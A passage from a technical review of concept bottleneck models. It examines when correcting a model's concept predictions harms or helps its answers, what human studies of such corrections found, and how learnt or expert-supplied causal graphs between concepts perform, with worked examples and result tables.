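where R_S is the average task loss after the corrections and R_∅ the loss without any. The residual stays fixed throughout. Harm is partial if S leaves some concepts uncorrected, and endpoint harm if S contains them all.

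An invented example shows how a correct edit can spoil a correct answer. A model has to decide whether a patient needs a plaster cast, and a cast is necessary exactly when there is a fracture. Its one concept is "fracture", and its residual stores

answer XOR predicted concept,

which is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they agree. The task predictor reads the concept and reverses it whenever the residual is 1. If the encoder misses a fracture, the residual is 1 and the model still recommends a cast. A doctor then notices the mistake and sets "fracture" to yes. The residual is still 1, so the predictor reverses the true value and recommends no cast.

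This model answers every case correctly until somebody corrects a wrong concept, which makes the answer wrong. It still meets both conditions exactly, provided that the encoder's error rate is the same with and without a fracture. Sufficiency holds because the true concept already determines the answer, and localisation holds because the residual alone gives no information about fractures. Training can push a model towards something like this, since it rewards a residual that compensates for the encoder's mistakes.

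The proof by Verghese and colleagues covers an incomplete concept set, where a model needs the residual. Their construction fits a model that predicts the length of a hospital stay. A fracture adds one day and an infection adds ten, each affects half of the patients independently, and "infection" is not on the concept list. The residual stores

predicted fracture XOR infection,

so the task predictor finds out about the infection by comparing the residual with the fracture concept. Suppose that the encoder is wrong about fractures in 1% of cases. In those cases, the model gets the infection right and the fracture wrong, so its prediction is off by one day. After the correction it gets the fracture right, but the comparison now gives the wrong result for the infection, and the prediction is off by ten days. The mean squared error rises from 0.01 to 1.

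In this example localisation holds exactly, and the residual falls only 0.08 bits short of the one bit that sufficiency requires. Verghese and colleagues can make this gap as small as they like by lowering the encoder's error rate, and the harm as large as they like by lengthening the stay for an infection. "Arbitrarily large" therefore refers to harm in squared days. The share of patients affected stays at 1%, and the added error is about 4% of the natural variance in length of stay. For a doctor, though, it matters more that every correction of a real mistake makes the prediction worse.

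The theorem contradicts Espinosa Zarlenga's paper less than it may seem. He had written that useful corrections also depend on the task predictor, so no property of the concept representations alone can guarantee them, and he called his conditions necessary rather than sufficient. Training with the endpoint loss would also favour a residual that stored the infection itself over this construction, because that residual would give a perfect answer after the correction. The open question was whether the endpoint loss also protects a user who corrects only a few concepts.

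### Harm along the way

Correcting a concept may not improve the prediction, because the endpoint loss covers only the case where every concept is correct. Correcting only some of the concepts can make the prediction worse, even without leakage. In the staircase example, a model that gets both switch positions wrong still gives the right answer. If a user corrects one switch, the answer becomes wrong, and correcting the other makes it right again.

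To reduce such harm, Verghese and colleagues add a monotonic loss. During training, a program picks a random set S of already corrected concepts and one further concept i, and the penalty is the average of

max(0, task loss after correcting S and i − task loss after correcting S).

It is zero whenever the extra correction helps or changes nothing. The full training objective is

task loss + λ_c × concept loss + λ_int × endpoint loss + λ_mono × monotonic loss.

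The monotonic term can change the residual and the task predictor but not the concept predictions. Otherwise, training could reduce this penalty by making the concept predictions less accurate.

The researchers first trained 10,500 small models on artificial data with five named concepts and between two and fifteen hidden ones, then tested all 120 orders in which the named concepts could be corrected. Without the endpoint loss or the monotonic loss, 84% of the orders passed through a harmful state. The endpoint loss removed the harm after all five concepts were corrected, but not after only some were. Adding the monotonic loss cut the largest harm from partial correction by up to 99.7%. The harm after full correction and the share of harmful orders both grew as the answer depended more on the hidden concepts.

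The experiment on bird photographs used 80 different lists of 50 attributes, with three models trained on each list and 512 random orders of correction tested per model. Correcting all 50 concepts raised the task loss by 0.0198 in models with neither the endpoint loss nor the monotonic loss, but lowered it slightly, by 0.0019, in models with only the endpoint loss. With the endpoint loss alone, 91.2% of the orders still passed through a harmful state, and adding the monotonic loss reduced this share to 51.4%. Task accuracy stayed at about 78% in all three kinds of model.

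These percentages make the harm sound worse than it is, because the researchers counted an order as harmful if the average loss at any of its intermediate states exceeded the starting loss by more than 0.00000001. With the endpoint loss alone, the largest partial harm averaged 0.0054, roughly the effect of lowering the probability of the right species from 0.600 to 0.597. The monotonic loss reduced it to 0.0004. Averages over all the test photographs can still hide larger harm to single photographs, which is what a user correcting one case would experience.

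The staircase example also gives reason to doubt that the monotonic loss is a good guide to causes. The predictor in that example used the correct rule, and correcting one concept did harm because the encoder had made two mistakes that cancelled out. The monotonic loss would still penalise this predictor. Training against harm can therefore make a model safer to correct while moving it away from the true relation between the concepts and the answer.

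### Incomplete lists and fallible users

Most correction tests assume a user who is always right. Skirzyński and colleagues dropped this assumption in tests with their fictional robots, which a model must sort into two types by their body parts. They compared perfect corrections with corrections from a simulated expert who is right about each concept 80% of the time and from a language model given the picture. The table gives the accuracy of the standard concept bottleneck model before corrections and after a user has checked all the uncertain concepts. An ordinary network reached 88%.

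| Concept list | None | Perfect | Expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts in the true rule | 84.5% | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.6% |
| Concepts listed from a sample of robots | 77.6% | 85.7% | 80.5% | 80.3% |
| The same list, labels from CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% | 52.3% | 53.3% |
| List written by a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% | 55.4% | 41.1% |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | 74.2% | 68.4% | 58.7% | 49.9% |

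The bottleneck model became more accurate than the ordinary network when it had the right concepts and perfect corrections, but not when it used the second list, because the sample contained only six of the ten kinds of foot. For the 40% of test robots with an unfamiliar foot, the correct value of every foot concept was "no", so corrections could not show whether the foot was pointed or flat. Even after all corrections, the model classified only 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others.

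Three other designs, including the concept embedding model, can pass extra information to the task predictor, but none of them beat the ordinary network on this list either. The embeddings did contain the shape of the unfamiliar feet, since a classifier trained on robots with those feet could identify it with 99% accuracy. A classifier trained on robots with familiar feet scored only 30% to 90%. An embedding can therefore satisfy a condition such as sufficiency and still be of little use to a predictor that hasn't learnt to extract the information.

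On the last three lists, even perfect corrections lowered accuracy. Skirzyński and colleagues then "corrected" each model with its own predictions, rounded to yes or no. Rounding left every concept answer unchanged, yet accuracy fell by a similar amount, because the models had relied on information in the exact probabilities that any overwriting removed. On the first two lists, true values helped more than the models' own rounded ones, so at least part of the gain there came from fixing wrong answers. Correction curves combine the effect of fixing wrong answers with the effect of discarding the exact probabilities. This control separates the two and is easy to run, but few papers include it.

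Making more corrections did not always help when the user sometimes made mistakes. With the true concepts, the simulated expert raised accuracy to 88.6% by correcting at most one concept per robot, but only to 86.0% by correcting all the uncertain ones, because some of the extra corrections were wrong. It also mattered which concepts the user got wrong. The language model and the expert were both right about 80% of the time, but the language model achieved only 11% of the gain from perfect corrections, compared with the expert's 42%. The language model's errors were concentrated on whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

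A second benchmark measures how much human work corrections save. The model checks whether a Sudoku board is valid through 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, and passes boards to a human when its confidence is low. At a target accuracy of 99%, the standard bottleneck handled 79.8% of the boards alone. When the human checked up to three concepts per low-confidence board, the saving was 81.9% after subtracting the human's effort, but it fell to 74.5% when the human checked all 27. These differences are small relative to the variation between training runs.

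### Unfamiliar images

Corrections would be most valuable when an image differs from the training data, because the encoder makes more mistakes on such images. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) reports a weakness in the leading models of the time in this case. The weakness may arise in models that use concept embeddings because the vector that a correction selects still comes from the unfamiliar image, so it may be unlike anything the task predictor was trained on.

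Espinosa Zarlenga and his colleagues built a model, MixCEM, that divides each concept's representation into a part for the concept and a residual part. They report that it was significantly more accurate than strong alternatives on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, with and without corrections. Even in his defence of leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that it may severely weaken corrections under distribution shift, and he does not try to rebut the worry that it encourages shortcuts.

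### Do people make useful corrections?

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, replaced the simulated user with 705 people. In one study, participants judged whether emails were fraudulent, using concepts such as "time pressure". In the other, they told two species of sparrow apart by features such as a striped chest. Each person classified ten items, and the model was right about eight of them. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of support, and the table gives the share of correct classifications.

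| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and concepts that users can change | 83% | 83% |

In both studies, people with access to the concepts did better than people without any help. But people who could change the concepts scored at most one point higher than people who could only see them, and neither group was significantly more accurate overall than people who saw only the model's answer.

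Participants largely used corrections as intended. In the sparrow study, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones. For emails, where the concepts are more a matter of opinion, they changed 22% and 9%. Participants were right about 88% of the sparrows for which they changed a concept and 79% of the others, but there was no such difference for emails.

The sparrow result is encouraging, but it compares cases that people chose to work on with cases they did not, so it conditions on their choices and is not an experiment. About a third of those who could change concepts never did so. When the researchers excluded these people, the remaining group's accuracy on sparrows rose to 86%, just significantly above the 79% for people who saw only the answer (p = 0.049). The remaining people may simply have been more careful. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but think it is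 unlikely to explain the whole gain, because excluding the same kind of people from the email study brought no comparable gain. However, care may matter more for sparrows, since anyone who looks closely can see their concepts.

### Why a better answer does not identify a cause

Suppose that corrections do help, on average and in every order. The gain then measures how informative the concept is. For an ideal predictor that already has the information K and then learns the true value of concept Cᵢ, the log loss falls by

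H(Y | K) − H(Y | K, Cᵢ) = I(Y; Cᵢ | K).

Mutual information is symmetric, so the formula gives the same value whether the concept causes the answer, the answer causes the concept, or something else causes both.

For example, suppose a disease affects half of all patients and a yes-or-no concept agrees with it in 90% of cases, with errors equally common in both directions. The image contains no information about either, so the model is right half the time. Correcting the concept raises the model's accuracy to 90%. This gain is the same whether the concept is an exposure that causes the disease or a symptom of it. But preventing the exposure would reduce the disease from 50% of patients to 10%, provided nothing else links the two, while suppressing the symptom would leave it at 50%.

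More test data of the same kind can't show whether the concepts are causal variables. A correction replaces the model's estimate of a concept with the patient's true value, and the test compares the new prediction with her recorded diagnosis. Testing a do-intervention would require knowing what happened to patients after someone changed the concept, and ordinary labelled image datasets don't contain those outcomes.

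A concept can also be a cause even if correcting it doesn't improve the prediction. In the plaster cast example, the fracture is the reason for the cast, yet correcting the fracture concept makes the recommendation worse. Skirzyński and colleagues produced a similar case with the robots' knees, which do help determine the type. They prevented the weight on knees from being negative, as a developer who misjudged the knees' role might. The true weight was negative, so training set it to zero. This made the model more accurate before corrections, because its encoder could only guess about knees. But correcting every concept now added only one or two points instead of about eight, and correcting the knees alone could no longer change the answer.

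## Can a model learn from data how its concepts depend on one another?

A user of a standard concept bottleneck model has to correct every mistake separately, even when one mistake makes another likely. The training labels could help, because they record which concepts occur together in thousands of cases. Some models learn only how strongly concepts are associated, while others also give each link a direction, and their designers call the result a causal graph.

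### Predicting concepts one after another

The autoregressive model that Marton Havasi and two colleagues proposed in 2022 puts the concepts in a fixed order. It predicts each one from the image and all the concepts before it:

p(c₁, …, c_k | x) = p(c₁ | x) · p(c₂ | x, c₁) · … · p(c_k | x, c₁, …, c_{k−1}).

Any joint distribution can be written in this form with the concepts in any order, so the order does not show which concepts cause which. For example, the model uses smoking to predict bronchitis if smoking comes first, and bronchitis to predict smoking if the order is reversed.

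A correction to an early concept passes easily to the later ones. Revising earlier concepts after correcting a later one takes more work, because the program has to draw many possible lists of concepts and give more weight to those that fit the correction. This is slow. Vandenhirtz and colleagues found that the autoregressive model took 14 times as long as an ordinary bottleneck to process the bird test photographs.

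### One distribution for all the concept scores

The stochastic concept bottleneck model of Vandenhirtz and colleagues avoids the fixed order. For each image, its encoder predicts the mean and covariance matrix Σ of a normal distribution over the concept scores, where Σ describes how the scores vary together. The model draws many sets of scores from this distribution and turns each score into a yes or no, so the task predictor receives only hard concepts. The model then averages the task predictor's outputs over the draws.

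When a user corrects a set S of concepts, the model conditions the other concepts, O, on the new scores. Their means and covariances become

- new mean of O = μ_O + Σ_OS Σ_SS⁻¹ (η_S − μ_S)
- new covariance of O = Σ_OO − Σ_OS Σ_SS⁻¹ Σ_SO

where μ holds the old means and η_S the scores entered for the corrected concepts.

Suppose that "yellow back" has a mean score of −1 and "yellow belly" a mean of −0.5. Both variances are 1, and the covariance is 0.6. A user reports that the back is yellow, and the program enters a score of 2. The first score has risen by 3, so the mean for the belly becomes

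−0.5 + 0.6 × 3 = 1.3.

The increase in the belly score from −0.5 to 1.3 raises the probability of a yellow belly from 0.38 to 0.79, so the model now predicts one. The variance of the score falls from 1 to 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, which means the prediction is also less uncertain.

The inverse matrix in the formulas prevents related corrections from counting twice. Suppose two scores have a covariance of 0.9 with each other and each has a covariance of 0.6 with a third, again with unit variances. Raising one of them by 3 lifts the third by 1.8. Raising both by 3 lifts it by about 1.9, rather than by 3.6, the sum of the two separate effects.

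The covariance describes how the scores vary together for a given image, not how often the concepts occur together in the data. If a photograph shows the back and the belly clearly, the encoder can predict both well, so correcting one adds little information about the other. Vandenhirtz and colleagues therefore let the covariance matrix change from image to image. They also tested a version with one matrix for the whole dataset, which users can display as a single map of related concepts. In both versions, the links between concepts are linear and have no direction.

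The table gives each model's accuracy before any corrections and the calibration error of its concept predictions, which is how far the predicted probabilities are from the actual frequencies. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes. The researchers took 143 concepts for it from a language model and labels from CLIP.

| Model | Bird accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Bird calibration error | CIFAR-10 calibration error |
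|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard bottleneck | 67.7% | 69.7% | 2.44% | 4.93% |
| Concept embeddings | 69.6% | 72.2% | 3.25% | 7.11% |
| Autoregressive | 69.2% | 68.9% | 2.73% | 6.07% |
| Stochastic, one matrix | 68.2% | 70.7% | 2.33% | 2.88% |
| Stochastic, matrix per image | 69.9% | 71.7% | 1.85% | 2.22% |

Learning the links therefore did not reduce accuracy, and it improved the probabilities that help a user decide which concept to check first. The larger benefit came when users corrected concepts. Concept and task accuracy both rose faster in the stochastic models than in the others, especially over the first few corrections. The autoregressive model caught up in task accuracy only when the user had corrected nearly every concept. Vandenhirtz and colleagues attribute this late catch-up to its task predictor, which had learnt from true concept values.

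All 112 labels in the bird data depend only on the species, so correcting the back colour helps the model predict the belly colour by narrowing down the species. The results therefore don't require one colour to affect another.

### Including the unnamed information

A residual channel creates a similar problem because it can keep information that fits only the old value of a corrected concept. Marcou and colleagues address this by modelling concept scores and unnamed residual scores with a joint normal distribution, so that correcting a concept also shifts the residual scores by the formula above. In the plaster cast example, a model that had learnt how the fracture and the residual vary together could update both and keep its correct answer.

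Marcou and colleagues also train with the endpoint loss, which they compute after updating the residual scores. They tested the model with 20 residual units on birds and on photographs of 50 kinds of animal, with complete and shortened concept lists. The table gives task accuracy before corrections.

| Model | Birds, 112 concepts | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 85 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
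|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard bottleneck | 69.6% | 47.9% | 92.3% | 68.2% |
| Stochastic | 71.3% | 49.0% | 91.9% | 68.4% |
| Concept embeddings | 70.5% | 64.8% | 92.6% | 91.9% |
| Residual stochastic | 71.8% | 68.2% | 92.8% | 91.8% |
| Ordinary network | 68.6% | 64.8% | 92.9% | 92.5% |

With the short lists, the residual channel recovered almost all the accuracy that the stochastic model had lost. The model still responded to corrections. After a program corrected all 22 bird concepts, the model named the species correctly more than 90% of the time. A linear classifier given only the true values of those concepts reached 84.9% accuracy, so the residual supplied useful information that the concepts lacked.

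The endpoint loss mattered most when the channel was large. With 500 residual units and no endpoint loss, correcting concepts barely changed task accuracy. Adding the loss made the large channel behave much like the small one. The concept predictions were about equally good with and without the loss, so the loss changed how much the task predictor relied on them.

It is less clear how much updating the residual contributes. The main experiments vary the endpoint loss and the number of residual units, but they don't compare an updated residual with a fixed one. Marcou and colleagues acknowledge that the update may be weak. A concept and a residual unit can vary together across images because the encoder predicts both from the same input. They may still be nearly independent for any single image, and conditioning uses only the dependence within that image. On the animal photographs, the first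 few corrections also made the concept predictions slightly worse on average, which suggests that a true correction can lead the model to change other concepts wrongly.

### Learning arrows between concepts

Predicting the effect of a do-intervention requires directed links between concepts. The causal concept graph model of Dominici and colleagues learns these links together with the rest of the network. The final answer is another variable in the graph, so developers don't have to decide beforehand which concepts lead to it directly.

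A model might have three variables: smoking, bronchitis and breathlessness. The encoder computes a pair of vectors from the image for each variable, as in a concept embedding model. The network makes a first prediction, v′, from each pair. It then predicts each variable again, as v, using that variable's own vectors and the first predictions of all the others.

At the start of training, smoking might depend on bronchitis and bronchitis on smoking, and computing each from the other would be circular. The duplicate layer avoids this by making every arrow run from a first prediction to a second one, as in v′(smoking) → v(bronchitis), so the program can consider both directions at once.

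A weight on each possible arrow sets its strength. The weights start from the conditional entropy of each pair,

H(vᵢ | vⱼ) = −Σ p(vᵢ = b, vⱼ = c) · log p(vᵢ = b | vⱼ = c), summed over the values b and c,

which is the uncertainty that remains about one variable when the other is known. Dominici and colleagues chose this quantity because it differs between the two directions. Suppose that 20% of patients smoke, and that 60% of smokers and 30% of non-smokers have bronchitis. The uncertainty about bronchitis given smoking is 0.90 bits, and the uncertainty about smoking given bronchitis is 0.68 bits.

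That difference is a poor guide to causes. For any two variables,

H(A | B) − H(B | A) = H(A) − H(B),

so it depends only on how uncertain each variable is by itself. Here bronchitis is the more uncertain one because 36% of patients have it, while only 20% smoke. The published formula also gives unrelated pairs the largest starting weights and gives a weight of zero to two concepts that always agree. It probably omits a step, since the finished model did find a link between two concepts that were exact opposites.

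Training then adjusts the weights. Any weight below a threshold, which starts at 0.1 and which training can also change, becomes zero, and its arrow disappears. To prevent loops among the remaining arrows, the researchers add the penalty

Tr[(I + (β/k) A∘A)ᵏ] − k.

A is the matrix of remaining weights for the k variables, A∘A squares each weight, I is the identity matrix, β is a scaling number, and Tr adds up the numbers on the diagonal.

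Two variables are enough to see how it works. Let β be 1, and suppose that arrows of weight 1 run both ways between them. The matrix inside the outer brackets is

[1, ½; ½, 1],

with the semicolon separating its rows. Its square has 1 + ¼ = 1.25 in both diagonal places, so the penalty is 2.5 − 2 = 0.5. If only one arrow remains, the matrix is

[1, ½; 0, 1].

Its square has 1 in both diagonal entries, so the penalty is 2 − 2 = 0. Multiplying the matrix by itself corresponds to following arrows one after another, and a diagonal entry grows only when a route returns to its starting point.

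The penalty forces the model to keep only one of the arrows "smoking → bronchitis" and "bronchitis → smoking", but it is zero for either one, so it doesn't favour the true direction. Which arrow remains depends on the starting weights and on what helps the network predict its labels.

The full training objective is to minimise

error of the first predictions + λ₁ × error of the second predictions + λ₂ × loop penalty.

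For the second term, the program replaces the first predictions with the variables' true values, so the network learns how bronchitis depends on actual smoking, without the encoder's mistakes. Dominici and colleagues also intend the replacement to reduce leakage. In their experiments, they added a small reward for large changes in the predictions when the program sets a variable to yes or no. On a set of simple drawn shapes, the average change was 17.5 percentage points with the reward and 6.9 without it. A strong arrow in the finished graph may therefore partly reflect this reward.

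When training ends, the program "unfolds" the graph by removing the duplicate layer. It first uses the image to predict the variables that have no incoming arrows. It then uses their values to predict the variables they point to, and so on to the end of every chain. If training has left a loop, the program deletes the weakest arrow in it.

### How well the learnt graphs worked

Dominici and colleagues tested two versions of their model. One learnt its graph during training, and the other used a graph that a separate causal discovery algorithm had extracted from the labels. The table gives accuracy over all variables, including the final answer. Checkmark is an artificial dataset with four variables. The researchers did not run the discovery algorithm on CIFAR-10 because it would have taken too much computation.

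| Model | Checkmark | Shapes | Faces | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 90.2% | 99.5% | 79.6% | 94.9% |
| Standard bottleneck | 90.3% | 99.6% | 79.0% | 92.2% |
| Concept embeddings | 89.1% | 99.5% | 79.2% | 92.0% |
| Causal graph, learnt in training | 88.2% | 99.4% | 78.2% | 93.3% |
| Causal graph, from discovery algorithm | 89.4% | 99.4% | 78.4% | not run |

The graph learnt in training cost at most two points compared with an ordinary network, and it beat both concept-based baselines on CIFAR-10.

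To test corrections, the researchers distorted the inputs so that the models made more mistakes, then measured accuracy on the variables that nobody had corrected. On the faces, the paper's model gained about 15 points after seven corrections, while the standard bottleneck and the concept embedding model needed corrections to every concept for a similar gain. Its accuracy on the final answer alone rose as much after three or four corrections as the other models' did after ten or eleven. The paper's text also claims a gain of up to about 25 points for uncorrected concepts, but the labels on the corresponding plot end at 10.

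These gains show that corrections help more when concepts are linked, but not that the links need a direction. In both baseline models, correcting one concept can't change any other. A stochastic model would have been a more informative comparison, since it updates other concepts without directed links.

The graphs were sometimes wrong, though both versions recovered the true one for Checkmark. In the shapes dataset, hearts on the right are large, hearts at the top are red, and the answer is yes for objects that are both red and large. The discovery algorithm found all these rules. The version that learnt its own graph predicted shape from size and colour from shape, and did not use position, yet it still reached 99.4% accuracy. If a user enlarges an object in this model, its predicted shape can change from a square to a heart, although in the program that generated the data, shape affects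 size and not the reverse.

The two versions also differed on faces. In the rules that Dominici and colleagues extracted, the arrow runs from "wearing lipstick" to "attractive" in the graph from the discovery algorithm, and the opposite way in the graph learnt in training. Changing "wearing lipstick" can therefore change a face's predicted attractiveness in the first model but not in the second, although their accuracy differs by only 0.2 points. In another example, setting "makeup" to yes as well as "lipstick" switched "big lips" to yes. Makeup doesn't usually change the size of lips, though big lips and makeup may often go together in photographs of celebrities.

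The researchers also tested whether a user can cut the influence of one variable on another, which they call blocking. In the chain A → B → C, changing A should have no effect on C once a user has fixed B. They measured how much of A's original effect on the answer remained after fixing the variables A points to. The share was 0% for the causal graph models on every dataset, between 98% and 100% for the standard bottleneck, and between 100% and 106% for concept embeddings.

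Dominici and colleagues explain that the zero follows from the design, since fixing B removes the only route from A to C. The result therefore confirms only that the program works as intended. The baselines have a direct arrow from every concept to the answer, so fixing B could not stop A from affecting it. On the faces, there was also almost nothing to block in the model that had learnt its own graph, because changing A altered its answer by only 0.04 percentage points on average before B was fixed. Blocking can still help a developer stop a model from using gender, provided that the graph contains every route from gender to the answer.

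Concept embeddings make it harder to guarantee that a learned graph relates only the concepts it names. On another artificial benchmark, the causal graph model reached 85.0% accuracy with all the relevant concepts and 85.5% with only a tenth of them. Dominici and colleagues attribute this to the embeddings and regard it as an advantage. But if accuracy doesn't fall when nine tenths of the concepts are removed, the embeddings must be carrying the missing information. An arrow labelled "smoking" may then transmit much more than whether the patient smokes. The graph correctly shows which embeddings the network uses for each prediction, but their names describe only part of what they contain.

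### A causal graph for an existing classifier

Researchers at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, designed *DiConStruct* for companies that already have an accurate classifier and don't want to replace it. It trains a second model, called a surrogate, to imitate the classifier's scores using named concepts and a causal graph. The original classifier still makes the decisions, so adding explanations can't reduce its accuracy. In the researchers' tests, a jointly trained concept bottleneck caught 47.5% of fraudulent transactions at a 5% false alarm rate, compared with 63.4% for the existing network.

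The first of the surrogate's two parts uses the input to compute one outside factor uⱼ for each concept. Training pushes these factors to be independent of one another by using an additional network, which is trained to distinguish the factors of real cases from sets that mix factors from different cases. If the factors still depended on one another, the graph would be missing a common cause.

The second part follows the graph. It computes the score of each concept from its own outside factor and from the scores of its direct causes:

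score of concept k = bₖ + score of uₖ + Σ wⱼₖ × (score of concept j), summed over the direct causes j.

The bₖ are constants and the wⱼₖ are the strengths of the arrows. The classifier's score has a similar equation but no outside factor, so it depends only on the concepts.

*DiConStruct* learns how strongly concepts affect one another, but takes the causal graph from an expert or a causal discovery algorithm. The researchers allowed no arrows in the graph from the classifier's score to the concepts. In one explanation of a suspicious transaction, "suspicious device" contributed the most to the fraud score, and the absence of "good customer history" raised the values of several suspicious concepts.

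The experiments used bird photographs, where the classifier had to recognise warblers, and a private dataset of 5.5 million online purchases. The table shows fidelity, which is 100% minus the average difference between the surrogate's score and the classifier's.

| Surrogate | Birds | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| *DiConStruct*, same arrow strengths for every case | 94.3% | 96.6% |
| *DiConStruct*, different arrow strengths for each case | 98.8% | 99.3% |
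| Concept bottleneck trained to imitate the classifier | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| Network without concepts | 96.3% | 97.9% |

The version in the second row receives the classifier's score, which it is supposed to reproduce, as an input when it computes the arrow strengths. The researchers attribute its higher fidelity to this. The version with fixed strengths is a fairer test of the graph, and it did less than half a point better than an imitation with no arrows between concepts.

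Two surrogates with different structures can therefore match a classifier about equally well. This supports Dominici and colleagues' objection to *DiConStruct* that a surrogate may reproduce a model's predictions without reaching them in the same way. An arrow from "good customer history" to "suspicious device" may exist only in the surrogate. The classifier may never compute either concept, and the customer's history may have no effect on the device. Feedzai's researchers respond to a different criticism, that their method copies the classifier's biases. They say it is meant to, because an explanation should reveal those biases. That answer works only if the surrogate reaches the biased prediction for the same reasons as the classifier.

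### Does the graph describe the model or the world?

De Felice and colleagues object that graphs learnt in this way capture associations rather than causes. Dominici and colleagues' own experiments support this objection. The loop penalty allows an arrow to point in either direction, the starting weights depend on how common each concept is, and a model with the wrong graph for the shapes dataset was still right 99.4% of the time.

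Dominici and colleagues reply that they aim for causal transparency, not the discovery of causes in the world. They accept that retraining the model on the same data may produce a different graph, but they don't consider this a defect because each graph correctly describes its own model. A developer can compare several trained models and pick one that doesn't infer income from gender, for example. They add that a model should sometimes differ from the world, since the world may contain biases that the developer wants to avoid.

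The reply is convincing for audits because the unfolded graph shows where the program uses a variable such as gender, although it does not show any information hidden in the embeddings.

This argument is less convincing for corrections, which the model passes along its arrows to improve other predictions. Passing them along helps only if the linked concepts still occur together in the cases where people use the model. In the coloured digits that De Felice and colleagues built, a learnt arrow from colour to parity would describe the model correctly, but entering the right colour would still make the model predict the wrong parity.

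Ordinary accuracy can't show which graphs describe the world. De Felice and colleagues compared the stochastic model with their own model, which follows a causal graph of the subject matter, on five networks with known causal structure, and the models' accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each. Labels sometimes contain enough information to determine an arrow's direction, as with the shapes, where the discovery algorithm succeeded. When they don't, as with labels for only smoking and bronchitis, a developer needs an experiment or outside knowledge to choose between the two graphs.

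## How is a causal graph of the world built into a concept model?

Suppose a developer knows from medical research that smoking causes bronchitis and that both cause breathlessness. She still needs a model that uses these relationships when it turns an image into an answer. One recent design recalculates the strength of every relationship for each image, while another learns the strengths once and uses them for all images.

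### Weights that depend on the image

De Felice and colleagues call their design a causally reliable concept bottleneck model. Developers supply the causal graph, which may come from experts or a program. The graph includes the final answer as another variable. The model makes a prediction in three steps.

1. For each variable i, the encoder g computes a vector Uᵢ from the image X. This vector stands in for the variable's outside factor in a structural causal model.
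2. A second network, r, turns the vector into weights, one for each direct cause of the variable: θᵢ = rᵢ(Uᵢ) = rᵢ(g(X)ᵢ).
3. The program predicts the variables without causes in the graph straight from their vectors. It then works down the graph and computes every other variable as a weighted sum of its direct causes:

Vᵢ = Σ θᵢⱼ Vⱼ, summed over the direct causes j.

In the Asia network, breathlessness has two direct causes, bronchitis and lung disease, where "lung disease" means tuberculosis or lung cancer. The equation for breathlessness is

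p(breathless) = σ(θ₁ · p(bronchitis) + θ₂ · p(lung disease)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns the sum into a probability. Suppose that bronchitis has a probability of 0.9 and lung disease 0.2, and that the network computes weights of 2 and 1 from the image. The sum is 2, so the probability of breathlessness is 0.88. If a user sets bronchitis to 0, it falls to 0.55. Another patient's image could lead to the same two probabilities but weights of 0.5 and 1, and the answer would then be 0.66.

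The changing weights make the model more flexible than a fixed weighted sum. A curve looks almost straight over a short stretch, so a model that adjusts its weights to each case can approximate a curved relationship. For any single case, the user still sees a simple sum with one weight per arrow.

Training fits all the variables at once by maximising

Σ log P(Vᵢ | direct causes of Vᵢ, Uᵢ), summed over the variables and the training cases.

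De Felice and colleagues gave the concept losses a weight of 0.8 and the task loss a weight of 0.2. They also replaced predicted concepts with true values a quarter of the time, as is done when training a concept embedding model. Every Uᵢ comes from the same image, and nothing in the objective makes these vectors independent of one another, whereas *DiConStruct* trains its outside factors to be independent.

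The program also drops every variable that has no causal path to the one being predicted. In the Asia network, lung disease causes both abnormal X-rays and breathlessness, but abnormal X-rays don't cause breathlessness, so a model that predicts breathlessness has no "abnormal X-ray" concept. This prevents a user from mistaking the X-ray finding for a cause of breathlessness, but it also means a doctor can't enter an abnormal X-ray as evidence of lung disease.

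Kalampalikis and colleagues use a mask to build a graph into a network. In a standard model, the vectors for all the concepts feed into every concept's prediction. The mask sets most of these connections to zero, so each prediction uses only the vectors of that concept's parents in the graph. This design makes it harder to pass a user's correction from a parent to the next concept, because the next concept's prediction depends on the parent's vector and not on the value the user changed. The program has to work backwards from the corrected value to earlier activations that would have produced it. Kalampalikis and colleagues make no causal assumptions and describe causality as a guiding analogy.

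### Accuracy with the right graph and the wrong one

De Felice and colleagues tested their model on labels from five textbook networks and on four image datasets. The table gives task accuracy. For the last two rows, they removed most of the concepts, leaving only smoking to predict breathlessness in Asia and six concepts to predict blood pressure in Alarm, a patient-monitoring network.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Standard bottleneck (linear) | Concept embeddings | Stochastic | Causally reliable |
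|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia (lung disease) | 71.0% | 71.2% | 71.1% | 70.7% | 71.4% |
| Sachs (cell signalling) | 65.8% | 65.4% | 65.9% | 66.3% | 65.3% |
| Insurance | 66.8% | 67.1% | 66.7% | 67.1% | 66.4% |
| Alarm | 62.8% | 62.7% | 60.8% | 63.4% | 62.5% |
| Hailfinder (weather) | 72.0% | 72.2% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 74.1% |
| Coloured digits | 91.2% | 93.9% | 93.7% | 94.0% | 94.2% |
| Faces | 75.0% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 72.2% | 74.7% |
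| Birds | 60.3% | 56.8% | 56.2% | 59.9% | 58.1% |
| Collapsed lung (X-rays) | 80.0% | 76.6% | 80.1% | 78.4% | 80.5% |
| Asia, one concept | 71.0% | 56.0% | 69.7% | 61.8% | 70.8% |
| Alarm, six concepts | 62.8% | 52.7% | 61.8% | 53.5% | 60.5% |

Building in the graph reduced accuracy little or not at all. The differences on the textbook networks are mostly within the variation between training runs. The bird task uses a "survival" score instead of the usual species label. The researchers used rules to compute this score from camouflage, flight and hunting ability, so that the data would contain longer causal chains.

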